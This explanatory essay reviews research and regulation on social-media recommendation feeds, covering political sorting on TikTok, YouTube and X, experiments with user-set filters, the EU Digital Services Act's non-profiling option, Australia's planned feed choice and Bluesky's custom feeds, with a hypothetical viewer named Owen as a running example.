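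Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tested the model against real data. The model also fits X better than TikTok, because the separation happens among the accounts people follow. Even the experiment that switched X's ranking on and off couldn't show which came first.

Generative recommenders, the newest kind, might behave differently. Older systems often treat each item as an unrelated number and score it. Generative recommenders instead write out a short code for the item to show, and similar items can share parts of their codes. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds by having language models play 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 shoppers for toys. In each of 15 rounds, every simulated shopper picked one item from a list, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on the choices.

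The generative systems generally kept showing each shopper a wider range of products, and shoppers' lists became alike more slowly. The range still narrowed somewhat, especially when the systems' codes came from purchase patterns rather than product descriptions. Larger models preserved more variety.

How people shop for toys is a poor guide to how they watch political videos, and a bored customer simulated by a language model may not behave much like a real one. The shoppers also had to pick something every time. In none of the three simulations can a user close the app, as a real person might if the feed became monotonous.

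### Political videos on TikTok

Among American adults under 30, 39% say they regularly get news from TikTok, according to a survey that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. Their own study covers 323 week-long runs, between April and November 2024, of automated accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, most of the accounts watched up to 400 videos favouring one American party, and for the next six days they watched what the For You feed showed them.

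Accounts that had started with Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side. Likes, views and follower counts didn't explain the difference, which came mainly from videos attacking the other party.

Real partisans might skip videos they dislike, which the accounts didn't do. The researchers could classify the politics of only the videos with English transcripts, which made up 23% of the distinct videos recommended, although they found no significant difference in a sample of the rest.

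A later audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), found a tilt in the opposite direction. It ran four accounts in January 2026 that began with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning videos, then watched and liked both kinds whenever they appeared. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), the accounts' political recommendations started at around −0.7 and ended at around −0.8. If the scale is the difference between the two sides' shares, left-leaning videos rose from about 85% to 90% of political recommendations. That is close to the feed that always shows the likelier topic, even though these accounts had no preference for either side.

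The researchers suggest that current events may have made left-leaning videos more popular at the time. The sample of four accounts is also very small. Together the two audits show that TikTok's feed can favour one side, but they don't establish a lasting bias towards either.

The January accounts followed up a larger test in September 2025, in which each account searched for 25 videos on one side of a controversial subject and then used the For You feed for about an hour a day. The accounts also watched any cooking videos that appeared. Each subject had eight accounts, split between the two sides. Over 15 days, TikTok recommended 5,117 videos about American politics to the politics accounts. It recommended only 735 videos about the flat-earth theory, 126 about vaccines and 6 about climate change to the accounts for those subjects, and cooking videos eventually dominated their feeds. Accounts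 that began with anti-vaccine videos saw an average of only two videos about vaccines.

Pecher and colleagues point out that vaccine hashtags are about as popular as political ones, so popularity alone doesn't explain the gap. TikTok may hold back subjects that attract misinformation. Someone who sought out anti-vaccine videos would have found it hard to keep seeing them without searching again, while someone interested in politics got a steady supply of political ones. Accounts that started on one political side mostly kept seeing that side, and the balance didn't shift further over the 15 days.

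### What YouTube's recommendations add to people's choices

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to ever more extreme versions of whatever they were watching, which others called going down a rabbit hole. Much of the early research seemed to support this. A 2022 review, *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, found seven studies of whether recommendations led to extremist material, and six implicated the recommendation system. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce the spread of what it called borderline content.

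Later measurements show little escalation. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon and colleagues (2023) had automated accounts follow trails of recommended videos. The most partisan accounts were shown very partisan videos from the start. On a scale from −1 (very left-wing) to +1 (very right-wing), the average video moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the most right-wing.

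Automated accounts that only follow recommendations can't show what a person would have watched otherwise. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, addressed this by having some accounts copy real people's viewing. They selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a large American panel, 32 of them centrist and 93 with substantial far-right viewing. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one took the top suggestion beside each video, one took a random suggestion from the same list, and one took a random suggestion from the homepage.

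On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels.

This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was pushing typical viewers towards extremes in early 2023. But people don't click on recommendations at random. Suppose a homepage shows 13 moderate videos and 2 far-right ones. An account that clicks at random will mostly watch moderate videos, while a person who wants far-right videos can pick one every time. Recommendations can therefore be more moderate than the viewer's own choices and still make extreme videos easy to find. The real histories may also include clicks on earlier recommendations, so YouTube may have partly shaped what Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the user's preference.

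The same researchers tested how long YouTube's recommendations keep reflecting what an account used to watch. They had some accounts play 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switch to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, far-right suggestions had almost vanished from the list beside each video. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90, and the homepage changed more slowly for accounts with a longer far-right history. A viewer who had lost interest in far-right videos could therefore change most of their recommendations in a few evenings, though their trust in the people who made those videos might take much longer to fade.

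Researchers can also separate the effect of the recommendation system from that of its users by watching what people do. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020 for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022). They used expert lists to identify extremist channels, which included those of white supremacists, and alternative channels, which presented discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The alternative category was broad, and its most prominent name was the podcaster Joe Rogan.

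Only 6% of participants watched any extremist channel and 15% any alternative one, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same kind accounted for 85% of the views of extremist channels and 93% of the views of alternative ones. About half of all views of both kinds came directly after a visit to another website. These viewers look much more like Marta, who searched for a forum, than like Owen, who watched whatever came next.

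Chen and colleagues also counted rabbit holes, adding one condition at a time.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was also of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person also didn't subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
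| The person also didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last column is less reassuring than the middle one. In a country with 100 million viewers, 3% would be three million people, though most of them might watch one such video and never return. The definition also excludes existing subscribers, even those who first found the channel through a recommendation years earlier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may have radicalised some of these people before 2019.

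Many participants had answered questions about their attitudes to women in 2018, two years before the researchers recorded their viewing. Those who gave the most hostile answers later spent far more time watching alternative channels. For otherwise typical participants, the researchers' model predicts less than a minute a week on these channels at the lowest level of hostility and more than six hours at the highest. However, participants may have already encountered such channels before they answered the questions.

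### Short and long exposure

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change minds by building an imitation of YouTube with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, participants saw a first video and then chose up to four more, each from a new set of four recommendations. In the balanced version, two of the four agreed with the video they had just seen and two disagreed. In the slanted version, three agreed and one disagreed.

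The slant affected what people watched. Compared with participants of the same ideology who got balanced recommendations, liberals with slanted recommendations chose a share of liberal videos 6 percentage points higher, and conservatives chose a share 12 points lower. Political attitudes hardly changed. Few effects were significant, and the largest of these that the researchers describe was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, for moderates whose first video was conservative. In a fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage. Whether the videos became more extreme or stayed the same made no detectable difference.

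The experiments could detect small effects. Moderates who began with a conservative video and then got slanted recommendations ended up with slightly more conservative views than those who began with a liberal one. But the slanted version was a mild filter bubble, because it based recommendations only on the last video watched. Someone who chose at random would have a 75% chance of picking a video from the starting side at the first choice, 62.5% at the second, 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth. That averages about 62%, only 12 points above the balanced version's 50%. A feed that used the viewer's whole history, as TikTok's can, wouldn't drift back towards the middle in this way.

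The average session also lasted only 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues warn that their results can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudging people towards more balanced news changed what they watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

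That makes large effects on most people less likely, though it still differs from letting a feed narrow for years. Owen's views may also be easier to change than views on gun control, which many Americans have argued about all their lives. He had hardly thought about home education before TikTok showed him the first clip.

### Whether an audience becomes a community

BookTok is the popular name for TikTok videos about books, in which readers recommend novels, complain about endings and film themselves crying over the last chapter. A viewer can end up among these readers as Owen ended up among home-educating parents, by lingering on one video and then another, whereas members of a book club have agreed to meet.

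Some BookTok viewers do become a community. The name helps, because people who have only watched can search for the hashtag, post a review and argue with the replies. Owen's clips have no such label. Booksellers have also learned to treat BookTok's readers as a group, and many bookshops now have a table of BookTok favourites. Colleen Hoover's novel *It Ends with Us*, published in 2016, became a huge bestseller several years later, after readers on TikTok took it up.

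Many people can act on the same recommendation and make a book a bestseller without talking to each other. Oprah Winfrey's television book club had an effect on sales similar to BookTok's, and most of its audience never met. But her viewers knew who had picked the book. On BookTok, individual readers make the recommendations and an algorithm decides how many people see them, so a viewer can't easily tell whether a novel is popular with readers in general or only with readers whose habits resemble the viewer's.

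People who only watch videos have little in common with members of a club. A viewer who hates a widely praised novel can say so in a video, but the recommendation system may show it mainly to people who also hated the book. In a book club of six, the other five members would hear her opinion even if they loved it.

When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States in January 2025, BookTok's regular contributors could look for one another by name on other apps. A book club that loses its usual café can similarly move to someone's kitchen, because the members have each other's phone numbers. But viewers who had never followed or spoken to anyone could not find the people they had been watching alongside, and a new app would have had to build its recommendations for them from scratch.

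## Letting users set the filter themselves

If the trouble with Owen's feed is that a system filled it without asking him, the obvious remedy is to let him choose what it shows. He might ask for a wider range of views on schools, ask for nothing but football, or never open the settings.

### Four versions of a news site

In an experiment published in 2017, Ivan Dylko, Igor Dolgov and colleagues compared filters that people set themselves with filters that a system set for them. According to Newswise's *Research shows technology may help speed political polarization*, they surveyed 600 students at New Mexico State University about healthcare, taxes and other political issues. A month later they asked the students for their opinions of a new website for news, without saying the studies were connected. Nearly 100 took part, and the researchers randomly gave each of them one of four versions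 of the site and recorded what they did for five minutes.

| | The user couldn't change the selection | The user could change it |
|---|---|---|
| **No filter at the start** | Plain site | User's own filter |
| **Filter based on the user's survey answers** | System's filter | Both filters |

People read more content that agreed with them and less that challenged them on the filtered versions than on the plain site. The system's filter had the strongest effect, especially in reducing what people read from the other side. University at Buffalo's *Study finds customized content on political websites hurts democracy* (2017) reports that the effect was particularly strong among political moderates.

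Filters set by the system may narrow people's reading more than filters they set themselves partly because the system changes the mix of articles on offer. If an unfiltered site offers ten agreeable articles and ten opposing ones, and a filtered site offers fifteen and five, someone who clicks at random will read half as much opposing material on the filtered site without having avoided anything. When users set the filter, any narrowing has to come from their own choices. The result for moderates may have a similar explanation. A committed partisan skips most opposing articles even on an unfiltered site, so a filter has little left to remove, whereas a moderate would have read some of them.

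A second paper by the same team, *Impact of Customizability Technology on Political Polarization* (Dylko, Dolgov and colleagues, 2018), reports that the system's filter had less effect when users could adjust it. Dolgov was gloomier, telling Newswise that people offered a way out of a preset filter mostly stayed inside it and at best looked for "one or two alternative opinions". Both accounts can be true, because a student might read only five articles in five minutes, and a single opposing one would then be a fifth of the total.

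The experiment is too small to settle much. With about 25 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it were at least about 0.8 standard deviations. Detecting that one filter weakens another would require an effect of about 1.1 standard deviations, if the second paper's groups were the same size. Small studies that find significant effects also tend to exaggerate them. Five minutes is too short for anyone to get bored with a filter and change it. The team planned a larger study of longer, more natural browsing.

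Dylko and colleagues also found that one-sided reading statistically accounted for a link between the filters and more polarised attitudes. But the researchers randomised only which website each student used, not what they read on it, so some students may have read more one-sidedly because their views were already hardening.

### Choosing a newspaper whose slant one knows

People who choose one-sided sources may still learn more from them than from a random selection. *Selective Exposure and Political Polarization* (Jo, 2019) describes a test of this with a news app built for the purpose in South Korea. Each day the app picked one of eight political issues and gave the user an article about it. Some users could choose the article's news source, and others got a random source. Users marked their positions on a scale from 0 to 1, and Jo counted a position as extreme if it was exactly 0 or 1.

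The users who chose their sources changed their views more than those who read random articles, and were less likely to end up at an extreme. A theory of self-made echo chambers would predict the opposite. Jo's explanation, reflected in the title of the working paper, *Better the Devil You Know*, is that people know how their usual newspaper slants the news, so they can allow for the slant and learn from what remains.

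A small calculation shows how this could work. Let *u* be a reader's uncertainty about an issue, *e* the uncertainty that comes from ordinary errors in an article, and *s* the uncertainty about its source's slant, all measured as variances. A reader who weighs the evidence sensibly will move towards the article's position, corrected for any slant the reader expects, by this fraction of the distance:

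*u*/(*u* + *e* + *s*)

Suppose *u* and *e* are both 1 and the reader starts at 0.9 on the scale. A familiar newspaper publishes an article that supports a position of 0.6. The reader knows the paper leans 0.2 towards the high end, so they treat the article as evidence for 0.4. Since *s* is 0, the reader moves half the way there, to 0.65. Now suppose an unfamiliar source supports 0.4, and the reader doesn't know which way it leans. If *s* is 2, the reader moves only a quarter of the way from 0.9, to about 0.78.

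This assumes that readers make the correction, which Nguyen's Paleo enthusiast was likely to forget to do. It also assumes that the corrected evidence is more moderate than the reader. If a newspaper is more slanted than its readers realise, trusting it could make their views more extreme.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The comparison between groups covers only 367 users, who answered on fewer than five issues each on average. Of these, 97 chose sources by name, 228 got random articles, and 42 chose without seeing names, using a display of where each source stood on the issue. This last group would have been the most informative for designing feeds, since a platform could add such labels to strangers' posts. But a coding error made nearly every source look centrist, so the experiment can't show whether a label is any substitute for knowing a newspaper from years of reading it.

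The two results don't conflict, because Dylko's team measured what people read and Jo measured what they came to think. Readers can narrow their sources and still become less extreme. Neither experiment tested a situation like Owen's, in which a system picks the sources and the viewer has never heard of most of them.

### The European right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling for each of their recommendation systems. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests or behaviour. Where a platform offers several options, Article 27 requires it to let users choose between them and change their choice at any time, using a control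 that is easy to reach from the part of the service where the ranking happens.

A feed without profiling can show popular videos, rather than posts in chronological order or only from accounts the user follows. TikTok's European version does this, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. If Owen lived in Europe and switched to it, the clips about home education would mostly disappear, because few are popular enough to be shown to everyone. He would see much the same videos as millions of other people, which is closer to the common experience Sunstein wanted than anything a personalised feed could give him. He would also lose any clips about fractions that he had found useful.

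The law leaves platforms some room to make the option unattractive. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but returned users who chose them to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025, in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and simple way to choose their feed and to remember their choice. Meta said it would appeal, arguing that European regulators rather than national courts should handle such disputes.

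A setting that keeps resetting can make people give up on a feed they still prefer. If someone who has to switch away from the ranked feed every day has a 5% chance of giving up on any given day, they have only a 21% chance of still switching after a month. A company could then truthfully report that most people who tried the alternative had gone back to the ranked feed.

Users who opt out of a ranked feed may also lose other functions. In the Australian Government's *Press conference, Canberra*, one journalist described having to opt out of Instagram's ranking repeatedly, and another said Europeans who opted out got a stripped-back app without instant messaging. If leaving the ranked feed also means losing touch with friends, staying in it is weak evidence that someone likes the ranking.

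### Australia's compulsory question

Australia plans to require platforms to notify new and existing users and ask which feed they want by default. Users could choose one that includes personalised recommendations or one made up of the friends and creators they follow. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* announced the plan on 8 September 2026, and Parliament passed the underlying law, the Digital Duty of Care, on 25 November.

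The plan doesn't make chronological feeds the default, although *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes it that way. The official announcement doesn't mention chronological order. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) notes that the second option determines which accounts the posts come from but not how the platform orders them. If someone follows 600 accounts and reads 50 posts a day, a ranking system could still determine which 50 they see.

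The law doesn't yet give users a choice of feed. According to the law firm Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care* (2026), the September draft didn't include this choice directly. The communications minister would instead use a general power to require "user empowerment tools". GeekRadar reports that the government was still consulting on the rules when Parliament voted, and that the wider duty takes effect after twelve months. Companies that breach it can be fined up to A$109.2 million or 5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

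Campaigners wanted recommendations to be off unless a user turned them on. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that Teach Us Consent, which led the campaign, considers the government's version consistent with that aim and now wants Britain to adopt an opt-in too. But when a journalist asked the communications minister, Anika Wells, why she had decided against an opt-in, she called the Australian version a "neutral choice". She expected many people to pick the algorithm, some for entertainment and others to support small businesses in their suburb.

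The difference matters because many people accept whatever setting they are given. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 30 firmly want a feed of the accounts they follow, 26 firmly want the ranked feed, and 44 don't mind which they get.

| How the platform offers the choice | Users who end up with the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Ranked by default, with an opt-out that only 10 of the 30 manage to find and keep | 90 |
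| Ranked by default, with an easy and lasting opt-out | 70 |
| Everyone must choose, and those who don't mind split evenly | 48 |
| Following by default, with an easy and lasting opt-in | 26 |

People's preferences are the same in every row, but the ranked feed's share ranges from about a quarter to nine-tenths. The third row is the least certain because a platform can influence how undecided people split. People would probably respond differently to a notice offering "posts picked for you" or "only accounts you follow" than to one offering "the algorithm" or "your friends".

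The value of the two options also varies by app. On Facebook, someone with 300 friends would still have plenty to read in a following feed. Owen follows no accounts about schools and perhaps a handful about football, so on TikTok he would be choosing between an endless feed and one he could finish quickly. A following feed also keeps any accounts that people found through earlier recommendations, as the experiment on X showed.

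An expert quoted in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* objects that the company keeps collecting data on people who have turned recommendations off, and keeps profiling them. The expert would rather make the safer setting the default and limit what the systems may optimize for. The Australian law isn't meant to reduce political sorting, so it shouldn't be judged on whether it does. UTS (2026) notes that the draft was concerned with harmful content and conduct and was unlikely to cover risks to democracy, which the European law covers.

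### Feeds that other people build

New Bluesky users start with a reverse-chronological feed of the accounts they follow, but they can subscribe to many thousands of other feeds, which outside developers build and run. Some show the week's most popular posts, and others cover political science or up-and-coming artists.

Subscribing to one of these is something like joining Marta's forum. The feed has a name and usually a subject, so subscribers have some idea of why a post is there and whose posts might be missing. They can drop one feed and keep the rest, without leaving Bluesky or losing their friends there. But subscribers don't have to speak to each other, and a developer can build a feed that favors angry posts. People can also choose feeds that show them only views they already hold. A conservative who wanted only conservative posts about schools could subscribe to a feed of them, knowing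 that it left out other views.

Bluesky's openness also lets researchers test ranking rules without a company's permission. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (*Nature*, 2026) describes an eight-week experiment on American users around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers collected about 20 million posts, estimated which ones each participant would probably engage with, then ordered them by a rule that depended on the participant's group. They measured several features of the posts, including whether a post was political, which side it favoured, whether it was toxic and whether it contributed to constructive dialogue.

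Each week, participants estimated how much of Bluesky's content was toxic political material and how much Democrats and Republicans disliked each other. Both questions bear on the awareness problem. The researchers could compare the groups' answers to see whether a different ranking rule changed people's impressions of everyone else.

The researchers assigned each participant a feed, told them to keep it as their default and look at no other, and tracked whether they complied. Participants also had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. So the experiment can compare how ranking rules affect people who follow instructions, but it can't show which rule people would choose, or whether choosing it themselves would change its effect.

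The end of the experiment is more relevant to choice. The researchers promised to tell participants in full how their feed had worked and to let them keep using it. The share who kept each feed would be better evidence that people accept a filter they never chose than eight weeks of compulsory use, although some would keep a feed just because they were used to it.

### Telling the feed what to do

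Some platforms now let people describe what they want in ordinary language. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a feature called Dear Algo lets a user write a post asking for more or less of something, and the feed changes for three days. In principle this suits the deliberate self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which would like the host to move the crisps. Owen could type "show me parents who are happy with their schools" instead of trying to teach the system by swiping.

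How far the feed obeys depends on how the company combines the request with its other aims. A simple way to do it would be

score = (1 − *λ*) × predicted engagement + *λ* × fit with the request

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. Say that a clip of a cheerful school play has a predicted engagement of 0.2 and a fit of 0.9, while the former teacher's latest complaint has a predicted engagement of 0.6 and a fit of 0.3. The school play ranks higher only if *λ* is above 0.4. At 0.3, the scores are 0.41 for the play and 0.51 for the complaint, so Owen would still see the complaint first. He might suppose that happy parents were hard to find.

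Even a feed that followed users' instructions perfectly would depend on what they thought to ask for. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts on Twitter by what users said they wanted, the posts shown were less angry but came more often from like-minded people. Owen would make his request only if he already suspected that the clips he had been watching were unrepresentative.

### Whether an option that few people use makes the sorting chosen

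People can't choose to keep a filter if they don't know it exists. In a study published in 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues found that 25 of 40 Facebook users didn't know the site filtered their feeds. Many had attributed missing posts to their friends' habits or decisions, when in fact Facebook had left the posts out. The researchers then showed them what an unfiltered feed would have contained. People's first reactions were surprise and anger, but by the end most were satisfied with what Facebook had been showing them, and months later they were about as satisfied as they had been before they knew.

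That outcome is awkward for critics of hidden filters, since most of the users accepted the filter once they could see it. But the evidence is old, comes from a few dozen people, and concerns a feed that still consisted largely of friends' posts. People who accept Facebook leaving out some of an old classmate's holiday photographs might feel differently about a feed that left out posts from contented parents.

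In YouGov's poll, Americans as a whole preferred chronological feeds, but the heaviest users leaned towards ranked ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. They may, but people who enjoyed ranked feeds from the start would also become heavy users. Age could produce the same pattern, since Sky TG24 reports that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age. To separate these explanations, researchers would need more than a single poll. They would have to ask new users which feed they preferred before they had spent much time on either, then ask them again a year later.

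Users claim to prefer chronological feeds, Hutchinson reports, but only about a quarter of the frequent X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using one when they joined the study, though it was one tap away. Hutchinson also reports that Meta and other companies say engagement always falls on chronological feeds. The companies imply that people don't know what they want. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a change to a feed can reduce viewing time and still leave people better off, and Hutchinson wonders whether less scrolling would be a bad thing.

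Walzer's standard, under which a tie is voluntary if people can easily leave it, gives platforms their best defence. A churchgoer who has never thought of leaving still attends voluntarily if leaving is easy, however few people leave. By the same reasoning, a ranked feed is voluntary if users have a lasting and well-signposted way to leave it, even if hardly anyone does. But the comparison works only for users who know how to leave, as the churchgoer does. Users who have never come across the setting, or who have to find it again every morning, are in a different position from those who have tried both feeds for a month and gone back to the ranked one, but the same usage figure can include all of them.

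Australia may soon make it possible to tell these people apart. If platforms ask every user which feed they want and remember the answer, those who pick the ranked feed will have made an explicit choice, which most users of ranked feeds never have. But they will have chosen a method of selecting posts, and Owen's problem is with the posts it selects. He would probably pick the ranked feed, because he likes football clips and his following feed would be nearly empty. TikTok could then keep showing him parents who have given up on schools.

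A platform would have to ask Owen to find out whether he accepts that part as well. It could show him a notice saying that a third of the videos he watched last month were about problems in schools, that nearly all of them were critical, and that he could have fewer of them or a wider mix. Mallesons thinks the Australian minister could require tools that include controls over the kind of content a system recommends, which would let Owen make the change. Those tools don't include a description of what he has been getting, and without one he may not realise there is anything to change.
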